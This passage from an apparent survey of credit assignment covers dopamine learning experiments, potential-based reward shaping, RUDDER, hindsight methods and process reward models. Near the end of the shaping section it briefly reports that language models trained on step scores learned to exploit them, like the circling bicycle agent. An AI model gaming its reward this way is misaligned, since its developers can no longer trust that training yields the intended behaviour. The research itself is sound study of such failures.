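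A later experiment tested whether dopamine follows the change in value or the value itself. *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an opinion piece in The Transmitter defending the TD account, describes mice that moved through a virtual corridor towards a reward. Researchers teleported them closer to the reward or farther away. Dopamine rose briefly after forward jumps and fell briefly after backward ones, as expected if it follows the change in value.

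### A challenge from the spacing of rewards

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested an assumption behind most versions of this account, that more pairings of cue and reward in the same period should produce more learning. Thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone and received sugar water about a second later. One group had 50 trials a day with 60 seconds between them, and another had 6 with 600 seconds between them. The researchers counted the trials before a mouse began to lick in response to the tone.

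Mice with long waits between trials learned in 8.8 trials on average, and those with short waits took 94. Total training time was about the same, so nine out of ten pairings in the short-wait group had added nothing. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared before licking did, after 3.6 trials with long waits and 36 with short ones. Across these groups and others with waits of 30 and 300 seconds, the number of trials needed was inversely proportional to the time between rewards. The rule broke down when trials were an hour apart, where it predicted learning in 1.3 trials but the mice took 3.6.

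In control experiments, mice that had only six trials a day, but 60 seconds apart, learned slowly. So did mice that stayed in the apparatus for another 55 minutes after those six trials. Extra tones without reward during the long waits did not slow learning. Unannounced chocolate milk slowed it slightly, to 12 trials, compared with the about 27 expected from the overall rate of rewards. The speed of learning therefore seems to depend mostly on the interval between rewards of the same kind.

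The delay from tone to reward was the same in every group, so it cannot explain the difference. The ratio of times used by Balsam and colleagues can explain it when every tone is rewarded, because making the interval between rewards ten times longer also makes the ratio ten times larger. Burke and colleagues tested the ratio against the interval by rewarding only half the tones. This doubles both the time between rewards and the amount of tone per reward, so the ratio stays the same. If the ratio determined how fast mice learn, they would need as many rewards as before. They needed 45 instead of 94, as predicted from the interval between rewards. Two of the ten mice never learned to lick in response to the tone, although they developed dopamine responses to it.

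Burke and colleagues explain the rule with a retrospective model called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations). When a reward r arrives, the model updates its estimate of how often cue c comes before such a reward. Bayes' rule converts this into the forward prediction that an animal needs:

$$P(r \mid c) = P(c \mid r)\,\frac{P(r)}{P(c)}$$

Both factors on the right should reflect the same stretch of past experience. The model updates the ratio of rates continuously, but it updates P(c | r) only at rewards. If rewards come a tenth as often, each one has to change the estimate ten times as much, which gives the observed proportion.

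In TD learning the step size α is a free parameter, and the theory doesn't require it to grow with the time between rewards. Burke and colleagues fitted a TD model that also assigns value to the waiting periods, but it did not reproduce the proportional relationship at any setting they tried. A version with α scaled by hand fitted licking almost as well as ANCCR, but it missed the final size of the dopamine response, and the scaling had no independent justification. Standard TD also predicts that once a tone has gained value, dopamine should dip as soon as the reward fails to come. The dips appeared only after 107 unrewarded trials on average, whereas the response to the tone appeared after 25.

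### The defence of the prediction-error account

The main experimental defence predates these results and addresses an earlier version of the challenge. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, taught mice that an odour led to water 75% of the time. They then gave some mice extra water without warning between trials, and both licking and dopamine responses to the odour fell. Other mice received the same extra water after a different odour. Their licking did not change, and their dopamine response fell less.

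In both groups the extra water reduced the share of rewards that followed the first odour by the same amount, so a purely retrospective measure cannot distinguish the groups, but a TD model can. Unannounced water raises the value of waiting, so the odour then brings a smaller improvement, whereas water with its own cue leaves the value of waiting about as low as before. This explanation depends on how the model represents the time between trials. Qian and colleagues found that a version with no states for the wait predicted no change in either group, and one with perfect timing predicted a drop in both. Being free to choose a representation after seeing the data would weaken the defence, but a recurrent neural network that they trained with TD errors developed a representation similar to their best hand-built one. A commentary published alongside the paper in *Nature Neuroscience*, *What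 dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), supported the prediction-error account.

The Transmitter's opinion piece adds that TD learning is a broad class of models, so the failure of simple versions does not refute it. Eligibility traces already look backward from an error to earlier states, so being "retrospective" does not clearly distinguish the theories. The piece also objects that ANCCR needs arbitrary assumptions to explain why dopamine dips further when a more probable reward is missing. These arguments address the 2022 version of ANCCR. They do not explain why the number of trials needed to learn is inversely proportional to the spacing between rewards, which a successful TD account would have to derive.

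*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026), from the laboratory that developed ANCCR, tested another of the model's predictions. The researchers taught mice that each of two tones led to sugar water half the time, then stopped rewarding the first tone. Mice that received no rewards in this phase quickly responded to the first tone again once it was rewarded. Mice that still received rewards after the second tone relearned the first about as slowly as they had originally learned it. This is consistent with mice updating their memory when they receive a reward. Each reward that didn't follow the first tone would lower their estimate of how often that tone comes before a reward.

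Prediction-error models can account for such a difference if animals infer hidden contexts, and one of the models Jeong and colleagues tested did so. They therefore separated the two phases. Mice heard only the unrewarded tone until they stopped responding, and more than two days later began sessions with only the second tone and its rewards. Hidden-context models predict that the first memory will survive, because the mice had already assigned the unrewarded trials to a new context. These mice also relearned the first tone slowly. In another experiment, they suppressed dopamine neurons whenever a reward followed the second tone, and the mice then relearned the first tone quickly. They interpret this to mean that dopamine at a reward controls whether the animal updates its record of what came before.

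## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the goal, 1998 to 2003

Temporal-difference learning can pass credit backward only after the agent has received a reward, and an agent that starts with random actions may never reach a distant goal. Designers therefore added small rewards for progress. They called this reward shaping, a term taken from behavioural psychologists who trained animals by rewarding closer and closer approximations to the behaviour they wanted.

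### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle with Sarsa(λ), a relative of TD(λ) that estimates the values of actions. The agent had to keep its balance and steer to a goal 1,000 metres away. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their report that the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Part of each lap took it closer to the goal and earned reward, and the rest brought no penalty.

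Klassen's slides simplify the problem to a row of four places, with the goal after the last one. Each move between places gives a reward of −1, and the move into the goal gives 100. The designer then adds 3 to the reward for every move towards the goal except the last. The totals without discounting are as follows.

| Route from the first place | Original reward | +3 for moves towards the goal | Also −3 for moves away |
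|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One round trip to the next place and back | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| 1,000 round trips | −2,000 | +1,000 | −2,000 |

With the bonus alone, the agent gains 2 points on the way out and loses 1 on the way back, so every round trip adds a point. After 107 round trips, it has collected more than the direct route would give. It can always gain more by making another trip, so finishing is never the best choice.

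Discounting can hide the fault. At γ = 0.99, the discounted return is about 51 for going back and forth forever and about 103 for the direct route, so the agent still prefers the goal. At γ = 0.999, the returns are about 501 and 106, so the agent prefers going back and forth.

The last column of the table removes the problem by subtracting 3 for each move away from the goal. This is equivalent to assigning the four places heights of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and rewarding the agent by the change in height. A loop ends at the height where it began, so its added rewards sum to zero.

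### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. A potential function Φ assigns a number to every state, and the designer adds to each reward the term

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where s is the state before the action and s′ the state after it. The theorem states that this leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever Φ is.

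The proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode of T steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first step adds γΦ(s₁) to the return. The second step subtracts Φ(s₁), discounted by γ, so the two terms cancel. Every potential between the first and the last cancels in the same way. If the term for the final state is zero, shaping lowers every policy's return by Φ(s₀). No action can affect Φ(s₀), because it depends only on where the episode starts, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

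The same sum can start at any state s, so shaping lowers both V(s) and Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for any policy. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), therefore doesn't change. This means potential-based shaping leaves the true credit of every action unchanged and can only affect how soon a learner finds it.

In a task that never ends, the term for the final state shrinks to zero because γ^T does, provided that Φ is bounded. An episode that ends needs a further condition, usually that Φ = 0 in every terminal state. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, credits Marek Grześ with showing in 2017 that violating this condition changes the solution that training reaches.

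Suppose a correct answer receives a reward of 1, a polished but wrong answer receives 0, and there is no discount. If the designer gives the correct ending a potential of 0 and the polished ending a potential of 2, the shaped returns are 1 − Φ(s₀) and 2 − Φ(s₀), so the wrong answer has the higher return. If both endings have a potential of 0, the last step subtracts any shaping reward that earlier steps added for polish. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the requirement of zero potential at the end of an episode also applies when training cuts the episode off after a fixed number of steps.

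If the potential must be zero at the end of an episode and only reaching the goal is rewarded, all runs from the same start that miss the goal end with the same shaped return, however close they came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore keeps non-zero potentials at the end of an episode to speed up learning, and gives up the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

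Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task. Some other bonuses are still safe. In the row of four places, where each move costs 1, a bonus of 1 for moves towards the goal is safe because a round trip still loses 1. If each move cost only 0.1, the same bonus would make a round trip worth +0.8. The potential-based form is necessary only for a guarantee that doesn't depend on knowing such figures. Bahrpeyma reviews later methods that preserve the optimal policies in other ways, for example by subtracting every bonus before the episode ends, but they need additional assumptions.

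### Using the value function as the potential

In the four-step word problem, the chance of a correct answer was 0.5 until the model chose the sound method and 0.9 afterwards. If Φ is that chance, which is the value under the current policy, and becomes 0 once the answer is complete, a successful run with γ = 1 looks like this.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ before the step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
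| Φ after the step | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Added reward | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Outcome reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shaped reward | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |

The shaped rewards equal the advantages calculated earlier for the same run. A learner that used only the immediate reward would now credit the choice of method correctly in the first run, whereas TD(0) with every value at 0.5 needed three runs before step 2 had any prediction error. The reward of 0.4 arrives two steps before the outcome and reflects what step 2 reveals about it. An intermediate reward can therefore provide information earlier without changing what is optimal.

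How much shaping helps depends on the learning rule. It doesn't help the uniform rule, which credits every step with the run's total reward minus the average, because shaping lowers every total and the average by the same 0.5. It most helps a rule that gives less weight to later rewards, because the reward for step 2 no longer comes only at the end of the run.

The designer has to supply the information in the added rewards, but someone who knew the true value of every state would already know most of what the agent is supposed to learn. Ng and colleagues suggested approximating the value of the optimal policy, and tested rough estimates on a grid where the agent had to walk from one corner to the opposite one. Each step gave a reward of −1, and a move went in the intended direction at least 80% of the time. They estimated the number of steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided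 by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential.

In a second grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Each flag raised the potential by a fifth of the route's estimated length, so if the route takes about 40 steps, each flag adds a reward of 8. A designer can therefore reward milestones this way with only a rough idea of how far apart they are.

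Newer systems learn the potential during training. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that the potential can change over time without changing the goal, as long as each added reward is calculated from the old state's potential when the agent leaves it and the new state's potential when the agent arrives. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving a potential based on judgements by a model that interprets images and text.

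### Shaping as a set of initial values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that an agent can get the same benefit without added rewards. His proof is for Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of Q(s, a) for each action in each state and moves it towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the best next action.

Take two such learners. One starts from estimates Q and receives shaping rewards. The other receives no shaping rewards but has Φ(s) added to all its initial estimates. After the same experience, the first learner's prediction error is

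$$r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

and the second learner's is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \big(Q(s', a') + \Phi(s')\big) - \big(Q(s, a) + \Phi(s)\big)$$

Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so it can move outside the maximum, and the two expressions are equal. Both learners therefore change their estimates by the same amount, and the estimates continue to differ by exactly Φ(s) throughout training.

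They also behave alike if their choice of action depends only on the differences between estimates within a state, as it does in greedy, ε-greedy and softmax selection. Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa and other TD methods, including those with eligibility traces. The result requires a fixed potential. If Φ changes during training, the optimal policies stay the same but, as Müller and Kudenko note, initial values alone can't reproduce the effect of shaping.

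A potential is therefore a first guess about value, which experience gradually corrects. In the word problem, shaping with the true values has the same effect as giving the learner an accurate critic at the start. Wiewiora warned that initial estimates below the optimal values can make the time needed to first reach a goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In environments without randomness, estimates that are too high keep that time polynomial, because the agent keeps trying actions whose estimates it hasn't yet lowered. A badly chosen potential can therefore slow learning severely even though it doesn't change the optimal policy.

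### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem compares policies by their true returns. It doesn't cover how quickly training will find a good policy, or which policy training has found when it stops.

In 2003, Adam Laud and Gerald DeJong partly explained how shaping affects learning speed, in work that Bahrpeyma summarises. They defined the reward horizon as the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. When shaping makes this horizon short, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task instead of the whole task. The reward horizon reflects both the timing and the informativeness of feedback, since a prompt reward shortens it only if the reward is informative.

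Even a perfect potential may not make learning fast. Müller and Kudenko trained a Q-learning agent on a 25 by 25 grid, using the optimal value function as the potential, so that the best moves earn a shaped reward of 0 and all others earn less. The agent converged quickly when its initial estimates were 0, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when they were 1 or −1. At 1, every untried move looks better than those already tried, so the agent has to try them all. At −1, trying a poor move can raise its estimate above those of the untried moves, and the agent may then keep repeating it.

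Another difficulty is that discounting can penalize small improvements. If the potential is positive, γΦ(s′) can be smaller than Φ(s) even when Φ(s′) is slightly larger, which makes the shaping reward negative. At γ = 0.99 and a potential of 50, any improvement of less than about 0.5 brings a penalty. Later rewards make up for it in the full return, but an agent at the start of training responds to the penalty first.

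Müller and Kudenko reduced such problems by adding a constant to the potential of all non-terminal states. In theory, this cannot change which policy is best, but it improved learning in their experiments, including those with neural networks. The theorem is about which policy is best for the task, not how well an algorithm learns. Some shaped values may be easier than others to fit for a network that estimates values approximately from its own earlier estimates.

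A wrong potential can also mislead a policy before experience corrects it. Suppose the designer of the word problem sets the potential to the values from the earlier critic that ranked the flawed method above the sound one: 0.5 before the choice, 0.3 after the sound method and 0.7 after the flawed one. While the learner's own critic estimates 0 everywhere, the immediate prediction error is again −0.2 for the sound method and +0.2 for the flawed one, so training favours the flawed method.

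Once the critic has learned the shaped values, it estimates 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 after the sound method and 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6 after the flawed one. The credits become −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4 and 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, which are the true advantages. But if training stops before then, the policy still prefers the flawed method. The correction may also be very slow if the policy has almost stopped using the sound method, because the critic can learn about that method only from runs that use it.

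Some effects of shaping may never disappear, because a task can have several optimal policies. Suppose the designer raises the potential by 0.1 after a neat formula at step 3. The final step subtracts the 0.1, so the theorem holds, but an untrained critic doesn't anticipate that loss, and the policy starts to write neat formulas. Once the critic does anticipate it, neat and untidy formulas both have an advantage of zero, so training doesn't return the policy to its earlier style. Rewards that aren't potential-based can also change which policies are optimal, and language models trained on scores for individual reasoning steps later learned to exploit those scores, much as the cyclist had exploited its reward for progress.

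## Assigning credit by cause instead of closeness, 2018 to 2026

A designer who adds intermediate rewards has to know in advance which states are promising. From 2018, several research groups tried to learn this from finished episodes instead, by training a second model to identify which actions led to which rewards. They wanted to replace the assumption behind eligibility traces, that the most recent actions deserve the most credit. Arumugam and Griffiths, in *On Temporal Credit Assignment and Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, liken this assumption to the post hoc, ergo propter hoc fallacy of concluding that one event caused another because it came first.

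### An early decision followed by noise

The umbrella problem is a standard test of credit assignment. The agent sees a weather forecast and decides whether to take an umbrella. It then goes through a long series of steps in which nothing it does matters, and at the end it stays dry or gets wet.

Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, used a version with 50 steps. The final reward is 0.02 if the first action suited the forecast and −0.02 if it didn't. Every earlier step gives a random reward of −0.08 or 0.12, whatever the agent does.

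Suppose credit fades with λ = 0.8 and the critic is untrained. The final reward reaches the first action with a weight of less than 1/50,000, while the random reward right after that action counts in full. With λ = 1, the final reward also counts in full, but so do about 50 random rewards, whose sum has a standard deviation of about 0.7. The agent has to average over roughly 1,200 episodes to reduce that noise to 0.02, the size of the effect it has to detect.

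An accurate critic would solve the problem, because its estimate would change as soon as the agent made the right or wrong choice. But the critic has to learn a value difference of 0.04 from the same noisy rewards.

### Sparse information

As Arumugam and colleagues see it, credit assignment is hard when actions carry little information about the return, even if rewards are frequent. Formally, a task is ε-information-sparse, for a small number ε, if

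$$\sup_{\pi_0 \in \Pi_0} I(A; Z \mid S) \le \varepsilon$$

where Π₀ is the set of possible starting policies. In a large grid with a reward only at the goal, a random policy almost always earns zero, so its actions reveal almost nothing about the return. A bonus equal to the negative distance to the goal makes the returns of different actions differ, and so adds information.

A task can be hard even when this measure is high. In the umbrella problem, each random reward takes one of two values exactly 0.20 apart, so the sum of these rewards can only take values 0.20 apart. The final reward moves the total up or down by 0.02, so anyone who knows the exact return can tell whether the first action was right. If the agent chooses that action at random, the action and the return share a full bit of information. A learner that averages returns can't use this pattern, but one that looks at individual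 rewards can recognise the two values that matter.

Arumugam and Griffiths later proposed a score, called misallocation, for how well an algorithm assigns credit. It measures how many bits each step contributes to the return, compares this profile with that of an optimal policy, and adds up the differences over training. However, a policy that always fails can get a perfect score. In the four-step word problem, an optimal policy always succeeds, so its return never varies and every step contributes zero bits. A policy that always fails has the same profile because its return never varies either.

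### Moving the reward: RUDDER

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduces its method with the example of a watch repairer deciding whether repairing a particular brand is profitable. The repairer knows the sale price but not the costs of repair and delivery, and delivery costs also vary with factors such as the weather. Averaging the profit over many watches would eventually give the answer, but the repairer can find it sooner by learning from past deliveries how much bad weather adds to the cost and attributing that amount to the weather, which leaves only the costs that depend on the brand.

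RUDDER does this in four stages:

1. It stores finished episodes together with their returns.
2. It trains an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory from step to step, to predict the final return at every step.
3. It gives each step a new reward equal to the change in that prediction.
4. It adds a correction at the end, so that the new rewards sum to the actual return.

If Ĝ is the predicted return, the new reward is

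$$\tilde r_t = \hat G_t - \hat G_{t-1}$$

with a prediction of zero before the first step. In the word problem, a successful run by the sound method would have predictions of 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 1, and therefore rewards of 0.5, 0.4, 0 and 0.1. The 0.5 is the chance of success at the start and is the same in every run. The other three equal the shaped rewards that a designer could supply only by knowing the true values.

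Each episode keeps its total reward, so the optimal policies stay the same even if the predictions are poor. With ideal predictions, the expected future reward is always zero, and the learner can judge an action by averaging the reward that comes immediately after it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates TD learning needs can grow exponentially with the delay. RUDDER's LSTM learns directly from the returns of complete episodes, which avoids passing estimates back one step at a time.

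The last state often contains everything needed to predict the return, such as whether the watch works. The LSTM could predict the return from that state without using the actions, which would put all the reward at the end again. RUDDER therefore feeds the network mainly the changes from one state to the next, so the network has to detect an important event when it happens and store it.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on three artificial tasks, each designed to expose a weakness of existing methods. In one, the agent makes 20 moves on a grid. If it starts by going up and then right, it loses 50 points immediately and gains 150 at the end. Any other start earns 50 points immediately. Nothing after the second move affects the return. RUDDER learned much faster than the competing methods on all three tasks.

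RUDDER's advantage was smaller on 52 Atari video games, where many rewards come soon after the actions that earn them. The baseline was PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, with generalized advantage estimation. RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and PPO on the other 20, and RUDDER had the higher final score on 29. It improved scores considerably on four games selected for their long delays. The researchers acknowledge that training the LSTM takes extra time, that it has trouble with very long sequences, and that its errors can create misleading rewards.

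Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, tested whether searching for causes would work better than a learned prediction. In his version of the watch task, one decision at the start determines a return that comes 50 steps later. His method counts how often each part of the state changes after each action. If the rate depends significantly on the action, the method treats that part as under the agent's control and gives credit only to the decisions that affect it. It identified the correct structure in all 20 runs and needed 1,532 episodes on average to make about 95% of decisions correctly, compared with 3,327 for his implementation of RUDDER. One run took 7,757 episodes, and the other 19 averaged about 1,205. The method requires a state that is small and that the agent can observe completely.

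### Weighing actions in hindsight

RUDDER predicts the return from actions. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) instead predict actions from outcomes. They regard time as a reasonable stand-in for cause and effect that learning can improve on. They train a model h(a | s, u) to estimate the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that outcome u followed. If this probability is higher than the policy's probability of taking a in s, the action made the outcome more likely.

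Bayes' rule shows why. The probability of the action given the outcome is

$$h(a \mid s, u) = \frac{P(u \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{P(u \mid s)}$$

and dividing both sides by π(a | s) gives the hindsight ratio:

$$\frac{h(a \mid s, u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(u \mid s, a)}{P(u \mid s)}$$

The right-hand side compares the chance of the outcome after action a with its chance under the policy as a whole. A ratio of 1 means the action did not change the chance of the outcome, however soon the outcome followed.

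The ratio also lets a run by one action provide information about another. To find the expected reward after action a, one would normally average over runs that took it:

$$\sum_u P(u \mid s, a)\,R(u) = \sum_u P(u \mid s)\,\frac{h(a \mid s, u)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\,R(u)$$

The right-hand side is an average over all runs from state s, with each reward multiplied by the ratio. The equation holds as long as the policy sometimes takes action a in s. Subtracting 1 from the ratio gives the advantage instead of the expected reward.

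In the word problem, take success as the outcome, with a reward of 1.

| Action | Policy's probability | Probability given success | Ratio | Credit in a success | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound method, step 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Flawed method, step 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Any wording, step 3 | p | p | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct calculation after sound method, step 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.11 | +0.11 | +0.1 |

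The credit in a success is the ratio minus 1. Multiplying it by the chance of success from that state gives the average credit, which equals the true advantage in every row. With an accurate hindsight model, even a lucky success by the flawed method raises the probability of the sound method, because any success is evidence for the sound method.

The ratio between an action's probability given the return and its probability under the policy also connects credit with information. Arumugam and colleagues prove that the average logarithm of this ratio is the information that a step adds about the return. For step 2, this is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, or 0.53 bits, the amount calculated earlier from the change in uncertainty.

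Harutyunyan and colleagues described two versions, one using future states as outcomes and the other using the return. In the return version, an action's credit is the return multiplied by 1 − π/h. This gives the sound method 0.44 after a success and the flawed method −4 after a lucky success. The averages are again +0.4 and −0.4, but rare successes cause large jumps in credit. Both versions need a hindsight model that depends on the current policy, so the model has to keep learning as the policy changes.

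### Conditioning on rewards: COCOA

Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, found a serious problem with using future states, which often record details of past actions that are unrelated to the reward. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the final state reveals which actions the agent took, so the hindsight probability is 1 for every action taken and 0 for all others. Each action taken then appears to have been necessary, and the method reduces to REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, which credits each action with all the reward that follows it.

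A language model that chooses one token at a time meets this condition exactly, because its state is the whole text so far. The finished answer contains every token the model chose, whether or not the token mattered, so hindsight methods for language-model agents have to condition on something less detailed than the full text.

Meulemans and colleagues proposed counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), which asks how much an action changed the chance of receiving a particular reward. The contribution of action a to reward r is

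$$w(s, a, r) = \frac{h(a \mid s, r)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1$$

and the method multiplies each later reward by this number instead of by a factor that fades with time. For a simplified task with one decision and one reward, they prove that conditioning on the reward alone gives the least noisy estimate. Adding further details about the state can only make it noisier, up to the level of REINFORCE. Information about the reward helps here, while extra information about what the agent did along the way gets in the way.

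They tested this in a corridor where the agent can pick up a key on its first step, then collects apples of varying value, and then opens a door to a treasure if it has the key. The door was 100 steps from the key. Given the true contributions, COCOA solved the task almost immediately, while the state-based method did barely better than REINFORCE. The state records whether the agent has the key, so the state-based method also credited or blamed the key for every apple. COCOA remained ahead when it had to learn the contributions, and its performance stayed fairly stable as the distance grew, while the other methods got worse.

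This version recognises rewards by their value, so its performance dropped noticeably when the researchers gave one kind of apple the same value as the treasure. A variant that learned features of the rewarding object, instead of using only its value, still performed well.

### A controlled test of delay and noise

Ramesh and colleagues found a flaw in COCOA that had not shown up in the key task. COCOA applies a hindsight ratio to later rewards but credits each action in full with the reward that immediately follows it. In the umbrella problem, this rewards or penalises an action at random on almost every step. Even with a perfect hindsight model, COCOA learned the right first action much more slowly than their method, R-HCA, which applies the ratio to immediate rewards too.

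The correction helps even when the reward isn't delayed. In a one-step task with two equally likely actions, the average rewards were −0.5 and 0.5, and the noise had a standard deviation of 5. The variance of the gradient estimate was 5.99 for COCOA and 0.11 for R-HCA. A single reward is weak evidence of which action caused it, so R-HCA makes only a small change to the policy. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, with a perfect hindsight model, R-HCA never has higher variance than COCOA in one-step tasks or in tasks with a reward only at the end. They also construct a case where COCOA has the lower variance because the immediate reward happens to offset noise in later rewards.

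In the umbrella problem with learned models, R-HCA learned fastest and COCOA was second. Both beat an actor-critic (a policy trained with advantages from a learned critic) at λ = 0, 0.8 and 1. Even at λ = 1, which removes the decay, the actor-critic wasn't competitive. Hindsight based on states did no better than the actor-critic.

Their main experiment varied delay and noise separately. A fruit falls down a grid 40 rows high and 5 columns wide, and the agent moves a paddle along the bottom row to catch it. The paddle responds only during the first L steps and then freezes. Four steps are enough to reach any column, but with L = 4 the agent has to wait about 35 more steps to find out whether it chose correctly. With L = 40, it can move the paddle until the end. A catch earns 1 and a miss −1, and every earlier step brings a random reward of +κ or −κ. Over an episode, these random rewards add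 up to noise with a standard deviation of about 9 in the high-noise setting (κ = 1.5) and about 3 in the low-noise setting (κ = 0.5).

At high noise and L = 4, the actor-critic with λ = 0.8 failed almost entirely, while R-HCA learned to catch the fruit. The actor-critic became competitive only when the paddle could move until late in the episode. R-HCA performed about equally well at every value of L, and usually better than COCOA. At low noise, the actor-critic performed best at nearly every value of L.

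The actor-critic could handle either a long delay or heavy noise alone. With λ = 0.8, the final reward reaches an action 35 steps earlier with a direct weight of only about 1/2,500, so success at long delays required a critic that had learned which early positions lead to a catch. The critic could learn this when noise was low. R-HCA doesn't use a critic and gained little from the easier conditions.

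The comparison has two limitations. Ramesh and colleagues chose the learning rates and other settings at high noise and reused them at low noise. Tuning them separately for low noise might have changed the gap. They also tested the actor-critic in this game only with λ = 0.8, so the results don't show whether it would have worked despite the early freeze if the decay had been slower.

The actor-critic did better on two standard tasks in which useful feedback closely follows actions. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole and earns a point for every step it stays up, the actor-critic and both reward-based hindsight methods reached nearly the best possible score, but the actor-critic learned slightly faster. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a simulated spacecraft, the actor-critic learned faster and scored far higher than any of the hindsight methods.

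Ramesh and colleagues suggest that Lunar Lander's rewards mix speed, tilt and leg contact, which makes it hard to infer from a reward which action produced it. They did not test this explanation, but it fits a warning by Meulemans and colleagues that conditioning on the reward has the same problem as conditioning on the state if every state has its own reward value.

### Whether credit assignment needs a causal model

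RUDDER, hindsight credit assignment and COCOA all train a model before they assign credit. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay by the researcher Abram Demski, argues that an agent generally needs a model of some kind to learn how to act. For example, a company whose profits fall can't tell from that number what to change. It needs some idea of whether the cause is sales, costs or the whole economy.

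Demski contrasts this with learning to predict. An observed outcome shows directly how a prediction should have differed, but the reward for one action doesn't show what the other actions would have earned. He calls this difference the gradient gap and suggests that learners close it by first learning to predict and then using the predictions to judge actions. On this view, even an actor-critic, which researchers usually call model-free, relies on a model, because its critic predicts future reward. Dividing experience into episodes also assumes that an action in one episode can't affect the reward in another.

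Demski calls the argument speculative and discusses a counterexample. A policy gradient method can credit every action with all the reward that comes after it, and the errors cancel over many runs. He notes that this still assumes that actions can't affect earlier rewards and that the agent keeps returning to similar situations, but it requires no knowledge of which action caused which reward. In the umbrella problem, such a method would eventually learn the right first action, although it needs about 1,200 episodes just to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. An agent can therefore learn without a causal model, but only slowly.

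Recency weighting can also be read as a causal model in which every action's influence shrinks by the same factor at each step. This model is wrong at every step of the umbrella problem, because the first action's influence doesn't shrink and the later actions have none. The error matters when the critic is uninformative, because the policy then learns directly from the false model. If the critic is learning well, the recency weights mainly determine how quickly its estimates improve, and the convergence proof by Daley and colleagues doesn't require those weights to describe the real causes.

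Demski's example of a bad way to pass credit backward is the "bucket brigade" used in classifier systems, which the computer scientist John Holland developed from the 1970s. These programs consisted of many small rules that activated one another. A rule that produced a good result received credit and passed part of it to the rule that had activated it, which passed part of that further back. Some rules accumulated credit by activating useful rules without contributing anything themselves, and this problem proved difficult to solve.

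## Grading each reasoning step of a language model, 2022 to 2026

Hindsight methods infer from finished episodes which actions mattered. When a language model writes out its reasoning, a reader can also judge each step directly. From 2022, researchers trained separate models to judge the steps. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step of a solution, while an outcome reward model (ORM) learns only from whether final answers are right.

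### How a process reward model works

A PRM usually starts as an ordinary language model. Its developers replace the last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a score between 0 and 1 at the end of each step. They then train it on solutions in which every step has a label, 1 for good and 0 for bad. If y is the label and r the score, training on a solution of K steps minimises

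$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\big]$$

which is small when the scores are close to the labels. *MM-PRM* (2025) distinguishes three sources of labels: people mark the steps by hand, a program samples continuations from each step and counts how many succeed, or a tree search decides where to sample. Some newer PRMs also write text. One kind, which *PRO-Step* (2026) describes, gives its reasons before it labels a step.

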